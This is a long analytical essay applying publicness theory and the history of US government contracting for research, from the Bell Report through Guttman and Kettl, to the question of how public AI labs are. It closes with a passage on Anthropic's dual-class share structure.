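For anyone interested in AI labs, the most important fact in the review is that political control, the main way government influences the labs, is the dimension with the least evidence behind it. This is partly because political control is hard to measure. A researcher can look up who owns an organization and usually where its money comes from, but political control may take the form of audits, inspections, performance reports or plans that need approval, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one measure.

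Weighing significant results against non-significant ones can understate the effects of publicness, because a small study with little chance of detecting an effect counts against publicness as much as a large, careful study that found none. However, Anderson reports that publicness seemed to matter more in studies that had small samples, looked at organizations at only one time, or took few other differences into account. Weak designs like these are the most likely to produce an effect that isn't there, so some of the reported effects are probably spurious.

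Summaries of the same 31 studies differ. In their abstract, Andrews and colleagues write that publicness affects efficiency and equity, although the size and direction of the effect vary from study to study. Anderson writes that publicness makes very little difference to performance. Both descriptions fit an effect that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. One would expect such variation if the effect of each dimension of publicness depended on the others, but few of the studies could check this because few included more than one dimension.

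### Following universities over time

Andrews and colleagues called for larger samples, more dimensions and comparisons over time. Jennie Welch's dissertation, *Public Finance and Outcomes in Higher Education* (2014), compared 152 public research universities in the United States over time. Its results were mostly negative. Hostility toward the theory is unlikely to explain them, since Bozeman and Rainey both sat on the dissertation committee.

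Welch measured political control through tuition. Some states let a public university set its own prices and keep the revenue, while others leave these decisions to legislators, governors or a central board. Welch used a survey of state finance officials to build an index of each university's authority over tuition. Welch expected universities with more authority, and therefore under less political control, to depend less on public money and spend less on public service. Welch also expected them to have a different mix of revenue, though it was unclear from theory whether the mix would be more or less diverse.

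In the data for 2010, there was some sign that universities with more authority relied less on public money. But the result depended on how Welch built the index, and it was significant under one definition of authority and not under another. The second test used data from 2002, 2005 and 2010 and compared each university with itself. Without its control variables, the model is

*Y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *bA*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

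where *A* is the tuition authority of university *i* in year *t*, *Y* is an outcome such as its reliance on public money, and *e* is the part that the model leaves unexplained. Each university has its own constant, *a*ᵢ, which absorbs everything about it that stays the same, such as its location or the wealth of its state. The coefficient *b* then shows what tends to happen at a university when its authority changes. Welch found no meaningful relationships in this test.

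The difference between the two results is a reason for caution about the rest of the literature. Universities with more freedom may rely less on public money because they have always been richer or more prestigious, in which case giving a poorer university the same freedom would not have the same result. But the test over time can detect an effect only at universities whose authority changed between those years, so it could easily have missed a real effect if few states rewrote their rules.

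Another of Welch's studies examined how much authority department chairs had in hiring negotiations. Several characteristics of the individual chairs made a difference, but neither a university's legal status nor the dimensional measures of publicness were strongly associated with the chairs' authority.

Welch also criticizes the common practice of using the share of public funding to measure political influence. Johns Hopkins University, which is private, received more than $260 million in federal stimulus money, but its own faculty had proposed the 480 projects that the money funded. Wayne State University, which is public, exceeded a state cap on tuition increases and forfeited $534,700 in state funding. Its 8.9% tuition increase more than made up for the loss.

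Like IBM in Rainey's example, Wayne State could afford to give up government money. Michigan owned the university and had set a clear condition on that money, but the university's customers would pay more than the state was withholding. The AI labs, with billions of dollars in private revenue, are in an even better position to refuse.

### Experiments on funding

Experiments can isolate one dimension of publicness in a way surveys can't, because the researcher controls what each participant sees. In *Resource Publicness Matters in Organizational Perceptions*, Xu and Li (2022) ran two online experiments about a hypothetical care center for elderly people. They varied whether the center got most of its money from government, donations or fees, and asked participants how warm and how competent it seemed. Participants rated the donation-funded center highest on both, then the government-funded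 one, then the fee-funded one. In the second experiment, the effect on perceived competence also depended on how the center described its mission.

In an earlier experiment by Brewer and Brewer (2011), participants were faster, more accurate and more vigilant when working on a government-funded research project than on a privately funded one. This result is not a safe basis for predicting how AI researchers would respond to government money, particularly those whose wealth depends on their employer's share price.

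Both experiments show that funding can have an effect when ownership and control are held constant. Neither provides the evidence most needed to classify AI labs, a test of all three dimensions together. Xu and Li observe that most empirical studies of publicness still focus on ownership, more than a decade after Andrews and colleagues called for research on all three.

### Anderson's case for studying management instead

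*The End of Publicness?* gives "a resounding no" to the question of whether publicness has a significant effect on performance, which is the basis for Anderson's proposal to study management instead. Most of the supporting evidence comes from health care, where public and private bodies often provide the same service.

Some of the evidence supports the conclusion well. Perotin and colleagues compared the experiences of NHS-funded patients in public and private hospitals in England. Each sector did better in some specialties or for some groups of patients, but ownership made no overall difference to the quality the average patient reported. Barbetta and colleagues found that public and private nonprofit hospitals in Italy were equally efficient.

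Other evidence that Anderson cites is hard to reconcile with the claim that public and private providers are alike in all important respects. Rosenau and Linder collected 179 assessments of for-profit and nonprofit health providers in the United States, covering access, quality, cost and charity care. Nonprofits did better in 59% of them and for-profits in 12%, while 29% found no difference or mixed results. Amirkhanyan and colleagues found that public and nonprofit nursing homes provided service of similar quality, and that both did significantly better than for-profit ones. In Germany, Helmig and Lapsley found public and charitable hospitals more efficient than private ones. These studies suggest that in health care it matters more whether an organization exists to make a profit than whether government owns it. They do not show that government ownership improves care, since most nonprofits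 are private.

In *Publicness, Organisational Characteristics and Performance*, Anderson (2013) tested whether four organizational characteristics were associated with four measures of performance in 164 hospital pharmacies in England. Proximity of control (how few levels of hierarchy separated the pharmacy from top management) was associated with the use of staff, the quality of work and employee satisfaction. The priority a hospital gave to financial goals was associated with how effective its management seemed. On this evidence, a shorter chain of command may matter to a pharmacy's performance regardless of who owns the hospital.

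But publicness and organization are not as separate as the argument requires. Another of the four characteristics was "diffusion of ownership", which Anderson scored from one for a clinic with a single private owner to five for a state-owned hospital. This is very nearly a scale of public ownership. Financial goals also overlap with publicness, because whether a hospital tries to make a profit or meet a savings target depends a good deal on who owns it.

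This leads to the best reply to Anderson, which is that management is one of the ways in which publicness has its effects. Suppose that publicness *P* changes how an organization is managed, *M*, and that management changes its performance, *Y*:

*M* = *pP*

*Y* = *dP* + *mM*

The total effect of publicness on performance is then *d* + *pm*. A researcher who holds management constant will find only *d*, the part that does not pass through management. If *d* is zero, publicness will seem to have no effect, even when *pm* is large. Andrews and colleagues report that the effects of publicness shrink once researchers take management into account, which may mean either that publicness never mattered or that it mattered by changing management.

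If a federal agency had to approve every new model from an AI lab, the lab would probably hire compliance staff, add steps to its testing and release models later. A study that compared it only with labs that had the same staff, testing and release schedule would conclude that federal approval made no difference.

Anderson's practical argument is stronger. A hospital manager can shorten a chain of command but can't change who owns the hospital, so research on management is more useful to that manager than research on ownership. Anderson also doubts that anyone will fund studies large enough to test all the dimensions of publicness and everything that might modify their effects. Rainey agrees that the ideal study would be very expensive, but wants smaller ones to continue because many have produced meaningful results.

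Even so, "a resounding no" is stronger than the evidence allows. Andrews and colleagues concluded that they could not say with any confidence whether publicness helps or harms performance, or which dimension matters most. They had only two studies of political control, too few to support a firmer conclusion. Performance is also only part of what people want to know about AI labs. A government order might change who could use a lab's models, and for what, without affecting the lab's efficiency.

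### Comparisons at one moment

Most of these studies compare different organizations at the same time. A survey might show that laboratories with more government influence do more secret work, but not whether the influence made them secretive. Agencies may have chosen to work with laboratories that already had guards and locked rooms. If government influence causes secrecy, a private company that comes under it for the first time would become more secretive, but if agencies choose laboratories that are already secretive, the company need not change.

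Research on organizations whose publicness has changed would be more informative, but Andrews and colleagues left out studies of privatization, which follow organizations from public to private ownership. This was reasonable, because they wanted comparable tests of publicness. Those studies would still be an imperfect guide to AI labs, because privatization changes a different dimension of publicness, and in the opposite direction. The banks that Walker and Bozeman described in 2010 are a closer match, but the financial crisis makes it hard to separate the effects of political control from those of near-bankruptcy.

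None of the studies includes an AI lab, and a larger survey would not help, because there are too few labs. The United States has about five frontier developers, counting Meta and SpaceX. The model in which political control alters the effects of ownership and funding has six coefficients. Since private investors own all five companies, researchers can't estimate the two coefficients that involve ownership, and estimates of the other four from five observations would be unreliable. Researchers can instead follow a single company's dealings with government over many years, as historians of military contracting have done.

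## What case studies of government by contract found

The United States began contracting out science on a large scale during the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, hired universities to do most of its research instead of expanding federal laboratories, according to Guttman's *Who's Doing Work for Government?* (2002), a lawyer's testimony to a Senate committee. The universities were responsible for results and deadlines but managed the work themselves. The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission kept the arrangement after the war, although no law required it.

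The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962) put federal spending on research and development at about $100 million a year before the Second World War and expected $12.4 billion in fiscal 1963. About 80% of the money went to institutions outside the federal government. Political scientists, lawyers and official panels studied particular agencies and contractors closely, and disagreed mainly about who ended up controlling whom.

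### Price's federalism by contract

Don K. Price, a political scientist who had worked on research policy at the Pentagon, called the arrangement "federalism by contract" in *Government and Science* (1954). In ordinary federalism, the federal government may pay for a highway, but a state with its own legislature and staff builds it. Price saw a similar division of labor in research. Congress votes money for a public purpose, and an agency chooses which projects to fund. A university or company with its own governing board then hires the staff, sets their pay and organizes the work.

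Price thought this arrangement let science serve public purposes under independent management. Scientists who would never have joined the civil service could work on federal problems without its pay grades and purchasing rules. Their employers could decline a contract, and because several agencies paid for research, no single office could decide what the country's scientists studied.

In *The Scientific Estate* (1965), Price called the result a "diffusion of sovereignty". He thought government could take on new functions without becoming a vast bureaucracy, because private institutions would share the work and some of the authority. John Corson, a New Deal official who later opened McKinsey's Washington office, was just as enthusiastic in 1971. But Guttman notes that Corson also remarked on how little awareness there was of the change.

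Price's contractors have something like a state's independence, but they don't answer to voters, which weakens the comparison with federalism. Voters can remove the governor of a state that builds a highway with federal money, while a company's directors answer to stockholders and a university's trustees often answer to nobody outside the university. Any democratic control over the contractors therefore has to come from the federal officials who write and supervise the contracts.

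A contractor's freedom also depends on the customer. Rohde's *Counterinsurgency on Contract* follows the Special Operations Research Office, a group of social scientists at American University who worked for the Army. At the start of 1965 they seemed about to gain more autonomy. That summer the Pentagon canceled Project Camelot, their study of the causes of revolution, after it caused an uproar in Chile. By the end of the year they faced more security classification, more restrictions on research design, and new rules that let the State Department interfere in their research. The office remained a contractor throughout, with the same owner and much the same source of money. Of the three dimensions, only political control changed much, and it changed within months.

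### Nieburg's contract state

H. L. Nieburg, another political scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same system. *In the Name of Science* (1966) argued that contractors had gained public power without public accountability. A company that manages a missile program chooses between rival technologies, and its choices affect which firms get subcontracts and which towns get jobs. An official who made those choices would have to follow ethics rules and answer questions from Congress. The company also faces little market pressure if the government covers its costs and nobody else wants the missile. In Dahl and Lindblom's terms, neither polyarchy nor the market exerts strong control over it.

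Dissent's *The Contract State* blames the inattention of political leaders, who treated each contract as a separate purchase and overlooked the general pattern, although contracts had come to rival taxes, tariffs and regulation in their effect on American life. The essay's term, "economic federalism", is very close to Price's, but the essay is much less enthusiastic about what the term describes.

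Project Rand, which produced studies for the Air Force, began as a contract project at the manufacturer Douglas Aircraft. Other manufacturers complained that Rand might recommend hardware that Douglas would then bid to build, so Rand became a separate nonprofit. A similar dispute over the intercontinental missile program led to another nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation. From then on, a contractor that advised on weapons could not be affiliated with the companies competing to build them. Guttman points out that this rule mostly protected the competing companies. Conflict-of-interest policy did not recognize a public interest separate from the companies' interests until the late 1970s.

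Price and Nieburg agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether officials could still direct the work once private bodies employed most of the people who understood it. Contracting was a clever way to get talent without bureaucracy if officials could, but it meant the contractors were governing if they could not. President Kennedy had asked for an official answer to much the same question in July 1961, before Nieburg's book or Price's second one appeared.

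### The Bell Report

Kennedy gave the job to David Bell, the budget director, and to the heads of the agencies that did most of the contracting, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and NASA's administrator, James Webb. Their staff sent questionnaires to ten agencies and 71 laboratories, universities and contractors, and interviewed people at 28 sites. The group delivered what became known as the Bell Report in April 1962.

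Bell's panel found a "serious trend toward eroding the competence" of the government's own research establishments. It partly blamed contractors, who competed with the government for scarce scientists and usually won. Some officials running major programs earned substantially less than the university or company employees who carried out minor parts of them. Contractors also got much of the interesting work. As good people left, agencies had fewer staff who could judge contractors' advice, so they had more reason to rely on contractors.

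The panel warned that decisions to contract out, each justified on its merits, could together erode the government's ability to manage its own research. An agency that reviews contracts one at a time won't notice the problem, because no single contract causes it.

The panel considered it "axiomatic" that full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress must themselves decide what research to do, who should do it, when and at what cost. Officials also had to be able to supervise the work and judge the results. Agencies needed enough technical competence of their own to do more than sign off on outside advice, and to prevent that advice from becoming "de facto technical decisionmaking".

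The panel thought that some other work probably needed federal staff too, though it involved no policy decisions. Examples were regulation, help with choosing contractors, and technical work closely connected to military operations. By that standard, an AI lab's employees who adjusted a model during a military operation would be doing work that the panel thought less suitable for a contract. This extends the panel's reasoning, which was about missiles and reactors.

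The officials who signed the report ran the agencies under review, which gave them a reason to play down problems. Yet they admitted that government, and the Defense Department in particular, had come "dangerously close" to letting contract employees exercise functions that belonged to top officials. Defense Secretary McNamara gained nothing by signing that admission, so it is probably true. The assurance that agencies were fixing the problem deserves less trust.

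#### Why good contracts need good officials

The panel wanted government to be a "sophisticated buyer", one that knows what it wants and how to get it. The usual research contract made this difficult. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses the contractor's cost *C* and adds a fee *F* set in advance, so it pays

*P* = *C* + *F*

The contractor's profit is *F* whether the work costs $10 million or $20 million, and saving money earns it nothing. The panel preferred a fixed price where possible. Otherwise, it suggested varying the fee to reward lower costs, better performance or faster delivery. In a simple version that rewards only lower costs, the two sides agree on a target cost *T* and the contractor keeps a share *s* of anything it saves:

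*P* = *C* + *F* + *s*(*T* − *C*)

If *s* is 0.2, a contractor that comes in $5 million under the target earns an extra $1 million, and one that overruns by $5 million loses $1 million. But government officials have to know enough to set *T*. If they accept the contractor's own estimate, the contractor can pad it and be rewarded for false savings. The better contract therefore requires expertise that the government had been losing by contracting out its work.

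NASA had received similar advice in 1960 from McKinsey, whose study appears in *Exploring the Unknown*, NASA's collection of historical documents. About 85% of the agency's appropriations went to contracts. Most of these were for equipment that nobody had built before, often in very small numbers, so the normal incentives to control cost and quality were frequently missing. McKinsey concluded that NASA had to replace those incentives with continual technical supervision. It was reasonable for NASA to hire a contractor to study how to manage its contractors, but doing so also illustrates the panel's point about where the expertise was.

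#### The case against tighter supervision

The Defense Science Board (1962), which advised the Pentagon, agreed with most of the panel's conclusions but not with all its remedies. It accepted that contracting could erode the government's competence, but feared that "effective technical supervision" would become so rigid that officials would tell contractors exactly what to do. Such control might suit the production of a finished design, but in research it would shut out some of the country's best sources of new ideas. The board had similar worries about limits on contractors' salaries because, in its experience, government restrictions tended to tighten.

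The objection has some force. An agency that supervises a research contractor very loosely has to take the contractor's word, but supervising closely enough to know everything the contractor does nearly recreates the government laboratory the agency was trying to avoid. Price's formula of public purpose and free management works only between these extremes, and officials need technical knowledge to decide how closely to supervise each contract.

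#### The question the panel put aside

Bell's panel also asked whether a corporation that gets all its money from government is public or private, and in what sense a company with almost no other customers takes part in free enterprise. It called these questions "philosophical" and declined to answer them, because it judged that the mixture of public and private served the national interest. One such company was the Martin Company, where military sales made up 99.2% of business in 1958, compared with 5% at General Motors. Perry and Rainey would later call a company like Martin a government contractor.

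Kennedy (1962) approved the report and sent it to Congress in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, and Congress passed a pay reform that October. Higher pay addressed one cause of the loss of talent but did not change the limits on how many people government could hire, which in Guttman's account mattered more.

### Guttman and the two sets of rules

Dan Guttman and Barry Willner published *The Shadow Government* in 1976, after contracting had spread from weapons and space programs to housing, transport and environmental agencies. They studied the consulting firms and think tanks that wrote plans and evaluated programs for these agencies. Guttman worked on the subject for much of the next four decades, twice as counsel to Senator David Pryor's investigations of contracting.

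Guttman attributes the growth of contracting to personnel ceilings, the legal or presidential limits on the number of federal employees. Politicians of both parties liked to announce that they were limiting the size of government, but they also kept creating programs. An agency with a new program and no permission to hire had to use contractors, whether or not the work was suitable for them. *Government by Contract* (Guttman, 2017) describes the system as growing on "automatic pilot", with no further White House review on the scale of Bell's.

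Guttman cites an estimate by Paul Light of the Brookings Institution that, in 1996, federal contracts supported the equivalent of 5.6 million full-time jobs and federal grants another 2.4 million. The government's official workforce at the time was about 2 million people. Most of these jobs involved ordinary goods and services, such as computers, food and maintenance. Guttman was more concerned about the smaller number of contractors who drafted rules, budgets and reports to Congress.

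#### Inherently governmental functions

In principle, contractors should not make the government's decisions. Since the 1950s, executive branch policy has reserved "inherently governmental functions" for officials. These are functions so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. Congress endorsed the idea in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998. But the concept is hard to define, as the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1992 after reviewing laws, court cases and policy.

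The Department of Energy inherited the nuclear weapons complex, which contractors had run since the Manhattan Project. In 1980, Pryor's subcommittee found that the department had about 20,000 federal employees and between 100,000 and 200,000 people on contract. In 1989, the subcommittee found that contractors were writing the energy secretary's testimony to Congress, apparently without the secretary's knowledge. The department also used contractors as hearing examiners in disputes over security clearances.

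The department argued that officials made the final decisions, since the secretary could review an examiner's decision and read out the testimony in person. The General Accounting Office rejected this reasoning. It judged the work by how much discretion and value judgment it involved, as Bell's panel had in 1962. This is a better test than checking who signed off, but outsiders can hardly apply it, because they would need to know what happened inside the secretary's office to tell whether the secretary exercised any judgment.

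#### Different law for the same work

In his 2002 testimony, Guttman complained most about the law that applies to contractors. A federal employee who works on a matter in which they have a substantial financial interest can go to prison. Federal employees also face pay caps and restrictions on political activity, and they may not strike. These rules generally did not apply to a contractor's employee at the next desk, who might not be listed in the agency's phone book. The Freedom of Information Act covers an agency's records, but courts held that it did not cover a contractor's, because a contractor is not an agency, even where it plainly made decisions for one.

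The two sets of rules make sense if contractors supply only goods and routine services and competent officials supervise them. Contractors had to disclose conflicts of interest, but under weaker rules that were poorly enforced. Between 1996 and 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid a company to help draft rules for recycling nuclear waste. The commission didn't know that the company was also a partner in a contract worth about $250 million to do such recycling until outsiders pointed it out. The Energy Department then hired the same company to review the environmental effects of recycling, and ended that contract after outsiders complained again.

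Federal purchasing rules adopted in 2011 have since narrowed part of the gap by requiring companies to screen for personal conflicts of interest among employees who help agencies with purchasing. The rules cover only that kind of work, and the company does the screening.

Courts draw a similar distinction when they apply the Constitution. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to respect individuals' constitutional rights because government had created it for public purposes and appointed most of its board, even though Congress had declared that it was not a government agency. Public funding alone does not create this duty. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Court ruled that a private school did not act as the state when it dismissed employees, although public money supplied at least 90% of its budget. The Court compared the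 school to companies that build ships and roads for government. An AI lab could therefore get most of its revenue from the Pentagon, and become very public on the funding dimension, without having to respect constitutional rights as a government body must.

Guttman was an advocate as well as an investigator, and the Energy Department, with its long history of contracting, is an extreme example. These cases show that agencies can lose track of who does their work, but they are little evidence of how common this is. The problem seems to have been widespread, since in April 2002 the Army's estimates of its contract workforce for support services ranged from 100,000 to 600,000.

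### Government by proxy

Contracts are only one way to have someone else carry out a public program. Lester Salamon, who studied nonprofit organizations, introduced the term "third-party government" around 1980 for a wider set of arrangements. For example, banks make student loans that government guarantees, hospitals treat patients at government expense, and states run federal welfare programs. In each case, the federal government shares some of its discretion over public money or public authority with an outside body.

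Salamon thought that scholars had missed this change because they studied agencies and programs. He proposed studying tools instead, such as loan guarantees, grants and contracts, since a loan guarantee tends to raise the same difficulties whether it pays for houses or for college. Indirect tools, where government acts through organizations such as banks or hospitals, attract political support because those organizations gain a stake in the program, but that stake also makes the tools harder to manage. Salamon was more hopeful than Nieburg because he thought government and charities could make up for each other's failings. Government is good at raising money and guaranteeing access, and charities are often better at fitting a service to the person who needs it.

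#### Kettl's smart buyer

Donald Kettl's *Government by Proxy* (1988) looks more closely at what goes wrong when government works through contractors, grantees, lenders, taxpayers who receive special deductions, and regulated firms. Each has its own goals and knows things that officials don't. An official can't order a bank to lend to a certain student, as a supervisor could order a clerk to do something, so the official has to rely on incentives and on what the bank reports.

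In *Sharing Power* (1993), Kettl examined several cases of federal contracting and some from state and local government, ranging from routine support services to the government's long-distance telephone system, the Superfund toxic waste cleanup and nuclear weapons production. The market worked better in some cases than in others. Many companies can mow a lawn, but hardly any could make plutonium parts for warheads. Officials can easily check whether a lawn has been mowed, while the Energy Department struggled to monitor its weapons contractors. In the Superfund program, the Environmental Protection Agency had to start quickly with too few experts, so it paid contractors to study sites and help it work out what should be done.

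Kettl concluded that a government buyer has to know what to buy, who should supply it and what it has actually received. Competition can help the buyer choose a supplier if there are several. It doesn't help an agency that can't specify what it needs or judge what it receives, which is when agencies most want outside help. Like Bell's panel, Kettl found that contracting changes the skills government needs but doesn't reduce the need for skill.

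The advantage of Kettl's design is that his cases vary. Guttman's cases are nearly all of agencies in trouble, so they can't show how those agencies differ from ones that managed well. Kettl could compare simple purchases with complicated ones and relate the difference to the market. He still had few cases, and complicated purchases differ from simple ones in many other ways, including how much attention they get from Congress.

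#### Four cities in the hollow state

H. Brinton Milward and Keith Provan studied government services that had almost no government staff, an arrangement they called the hollow state. In its pure form, government only negotiates, monitors and evaluates contracts, and other organizations do everything else. How hollow a government is depends on how many organizations stand between the public money and the person it is meant to help.

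Provan and Milward's best-known study, published in 1995, compared the networks of mostly nonprofit agencies that served people with severe mental illness in Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. They surveyed the agencies in each city about their dealings with one another, such as referrals and shared programs, and used the answers to map each network. To measure results, they asked a sample of clients, the clients' families and their case managers how the clients were doing. Few earlier studies of contracting had asked clients.

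Providence did best and Tucson worst. Providence had a single strong agency at the center of its network, and the state controlled the money directly. In Tucson, state money passed through a private intermediary before it reached most of the agencies. Stability and generous funding also seemed to help, but the number of links among agencies did not explain how well clients did.

Provan and Milward were right to call their theory preliminary, because a comparison of four cities can't separate four explanations. If the city with the best results has central coordination, direct state control and more money, any of these might be the cause. But the findings challenge the idea that government can improve any contracted service by making suppliers compete more often. In later work, Provan and Milward argued that frequent rebidding disrupts the relationships a network depends on. An agency that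 disciplines a supplier by threatening to replace it may lose some of the cooperation that makes the service work.

#### How large the shift was

By 2010 many scholars assumed that government had moved from doing things itself to managing others who did them. Carolyn Heinrich, Laurence Lynn and Milward questioned this in the article "A State of Agents?" and found that claims of such a large transformation went well beyond the evidence. American governments had relied on private bodies long before anyone spoke of a hollow state, and legislatures, budgets and agency hierarchies still shaped most public programs. Lynn and Carolyn Hill had earlier reviewed more than 800 studies of governance and found that most still concerned hierarchical relationships. Milward's involvement gives the challenge more weight because he had helped to popularize the idea of the hollow state.

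Hill and Lynn's evidence is indirect, because what researchers study may lag behind what governments do, but the challenge seems right about government as a whole. Light's estimate covers a single year, so it can't show a trend. Some of the supposed shift also did not occur. Guttman points out that the Clinton administration announced in the 1990s that it would "privatize" the cleanup of weapons sites, although private contractors had always done that work. The Congressional Research Service's *Privatization and the Federal Government* treats privatization as a matter of degree, in which government transfers one or more parts of a service. Two scholars can therefore disagree about whether any of a program with public money and private staff has left government.

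For research and development, by contrast, Bell's panel had figures for the period of growth, and it reported a steady fall in the share of federal research that the government did itself. The shift therefore did occur in the field most relevant to AI labs, and most of it had happened by 1962.

### Contracting to get around the law

The law professor Jon Michaels argues that some officials contract out to gain control, whereas most of these writers assume that officials do it to get expertise or save money and then lose some control by accident. In "Privatization's Pretensions" (2010), he describes "workarounds", in which an agency uses a contractor to pursue a policy goal that its own employees could not legally pursue or would find much harder to achieve. The agency presents the contract as a way to improve efficiency.

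If Congress limits how many troops the president may send to a country, military contractors may not count toward the limit, so the president can expand the operation without asking Congress to raise it. Similarly, if privacy law restricts what an agency may collect about citizens, the agency can buy data it could not easily have gathered from a commercial broker, which faces fewer restrictions. In *Constitutional Coup* (2017), Michaels extends the argument to the civil service, whose members can refuse improper orders because political appointees can't easily fire them. Contractors lack that protection, so an agency that wants obedience may prefer them.

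NASA is an early example of the mechanism, though not of bad intent. Federal employees at the Marshall Space Flight Center lost their jobs while contractors did similar work there. Their union sued, arguing that the contractors were in effect federal employees and that using them broke civil service law. In 1978 a federal appeals court acknowledged that NASA had used support contracts to overcome its personnel ceilings, but it ruled for the agency because Congress had separately authorized NASA to use contractors.

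The ruling raises a difficulty for Michaels. Congress had capped NASA's staff, demanded an enormous research program and permitted contracts, so it is hard to argue that NASA used contracts to evade the will of Congress. Proving a workaround requires evidence of why officials chose a contract, and they rarely write down an improper reason. The "Nixon Personnel Manual", which came to light during the Watergate hearings, accused the Johnson administration of capping federal employment and then giving the work to friendly consulting firms at a higher price, but it is not an impartial source.

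The argument is awkward for publicness theory because it implies that a company can become more public in the empirical sense as the program it works on becomes less accountable to the legislature. A contract of this kind raises the company's publicness score, as other government contracts do. But government agreed to it to free itself from legal limits, so total public authority over the work may have fallen.

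### The contractor's influence on its customer

The three dimensions of publicness measure government's influence on an organization but not the organization's influence on government, which is the subject of most of the contracting literature. President Eisenhower warned of the "unwarranted influence" of a military-industrial complex in his 1961 farewell address.

Expertise is one source of such influence. Contractors who write the specifications for a weapon, or the first draft of a rule, can decide many questions before an official sees the document. Their interests may differ from the government's even if nobody behaves badly. Guttman describes how, in 1998, the government privatized the US Enrichment Corporation, which produced uranium fuel, and left it responsible for carrying out an agreement to buy uranium from Russia's nuclear weapons. The agreement was meant to keep bomb material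 off the market, which could conflict with the company's duty to make money on uranium for its investors.

Politics is another source. In May 1961, as Kennedy prepared to announce the moon program, Webb sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that NASA later published. Webb reported that Albert Thomas, the Houston congressman who chaired the subcommittee that controlled NASA's money, and George Brown, of the Houston construction firm Brown and Root, were eager to see Rice University take part. He wrote that no commitments had been made, but that building up research and engineering in the Southwest would attract strong support and help the program through Congress "with minimum political in-fighting". NASA later chose Houston as the site of its Manned Spacecraft Center.

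It isn't obvious whether NASA was using its contractors or the reverse. Contracts were a good way for Webb to get the allies he wanted, but those allies would later defend the program against anyone who tried to cut it, including a future NASA administrator. Guttman's testimony suggests that this was partly intentional, since postwar reformers had counted on private contractors for political support as well as expertise.

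Adding one more measure to the funding dimension would capture some of this. Let *r* be the share of a company's revenue that comes from government, and let *g* be the share of some necessary service that government gets from that company. The usual measure of public funding is *r*, which indicates roughly how much the company would lose if the relationship ended. Government's loss would depend on *g* and on how long it would take to replace the company. The Martin Company's *r* was 0.992 in 1958, so it could hardly refuse government. Government could hardly refuse Martin either if no other company could make a certain missile.

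| | Government can easily replace the company (low *g*) | Government can't easily replace the company (high *g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Company depends on government (high *r*) | Government has the upper hand | Each depends on the other |
| Company has other customers (low *r*) | Either can walk away | The company has the upper hand |

This scheme extends the theory beyond what the publicness literature proposes, and it simplifies a great deal. Government, unlike an ordinary customer, can also pass laws, so a company in the lower right cell may have an advantage in negotiating a contract and still lose if officials turn to legal orders. But the table shows why a company can get a small share of its revenue from government and still have a close relationship with it. Publicness scores would class a company in the lower right cell as almost entirely private, although it might have more influence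 over national policy than Martin ever did. Whether any AI lab belongs in that cell depends partly on how much agencies rely on its models.

Contractors' influence can also be useful. Bell's panel thought that organizations like Rand were valuable mainly for their detachment, and that an agency would lose that benefit if it controlled them too tightly. An adviser that depends on one client has a strong reason to tell that client what it wants to hear. The panel therefore saw no reason to discourage Rand from taking other clients, in and out of government. It thought a single client made more sense for Aerospace, which acted as the Air Force's agent in managing programs, at least for a time.

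### What chosen cases can support

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. The case of the Energy Department's testimony, for example, disproved the claim that officials always do the government's thinking. Cases can also show how a result came about. The Bell panel's account of how pay differences led to weaker supervision is more informative than a correlation between contracting and poor results would be.

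Case studies can't show how often agencies lose control of their contractors, because researchers tend to choose cases in which something went wrong. If one agency in fifty loses control and researchers study only that one, every published case will show a loss of control. Kettl partly avoided this problem by including cases with better results, as did Provan and Milward. Bell's panel partly avoided it by surveying many institutions at once.

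One would most expect contractors to dominate in nuclear weapons and space programs, because the work is secret or unprecedented and there are few suppliers. Their dominance there is therefore weak evidence about agencies that buy ordinary services. It may be more relevant to AI, which also has few leading suppliers and a customer that finds the product hard to evaluate.

The comparison with AI labs is weaker on funding, because government paid for most of what the aerospace and nuclear contractors knew, while frontier labs rely mainly on private investors and customers. A Pentagon official in 1962 who distrusted a contractor's advice could sometimes ask a government laboratory that had once done similar work, but no government laboratory has ever built AI models at the scale of the frontier labs.

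## What company filings and share proposals show about ownership

Private investors own the main American frontier labs, so the core approach classifies all of them as private. But the people who own most of a lab's stock usually don't choose its directors. The founders of Google and Meta hold most of the votes at their companies through shares that carry ten votes each, and Anthropic and OpenAI have separated financial stakes from voting power even further. A government could similarly own a tenth of a lab and have no say in how it is run, or own a single share that lets it veto the lab's plans.

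### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock. The offering was for Class A shares, which carry one vote each and a claim on the company's value. Class N shares carry the same financial rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the holders of Class N shares are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google. The other three classes carry voting rights but no financial rights.

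A company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own together holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The Class A shares divide the other 49.9%, however many exist. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The founders' financial stake is far smaller. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares and that a block of 846.8 million Class N shares is about 5% of the company, so the seven together would own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders' voting majority intact.

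The Class A shares normally carry 49.9% of the general vote, so someone who bought a fifth of them would have about 10%. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes, and the same buyer's effective vote rises to 20%. The Class F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

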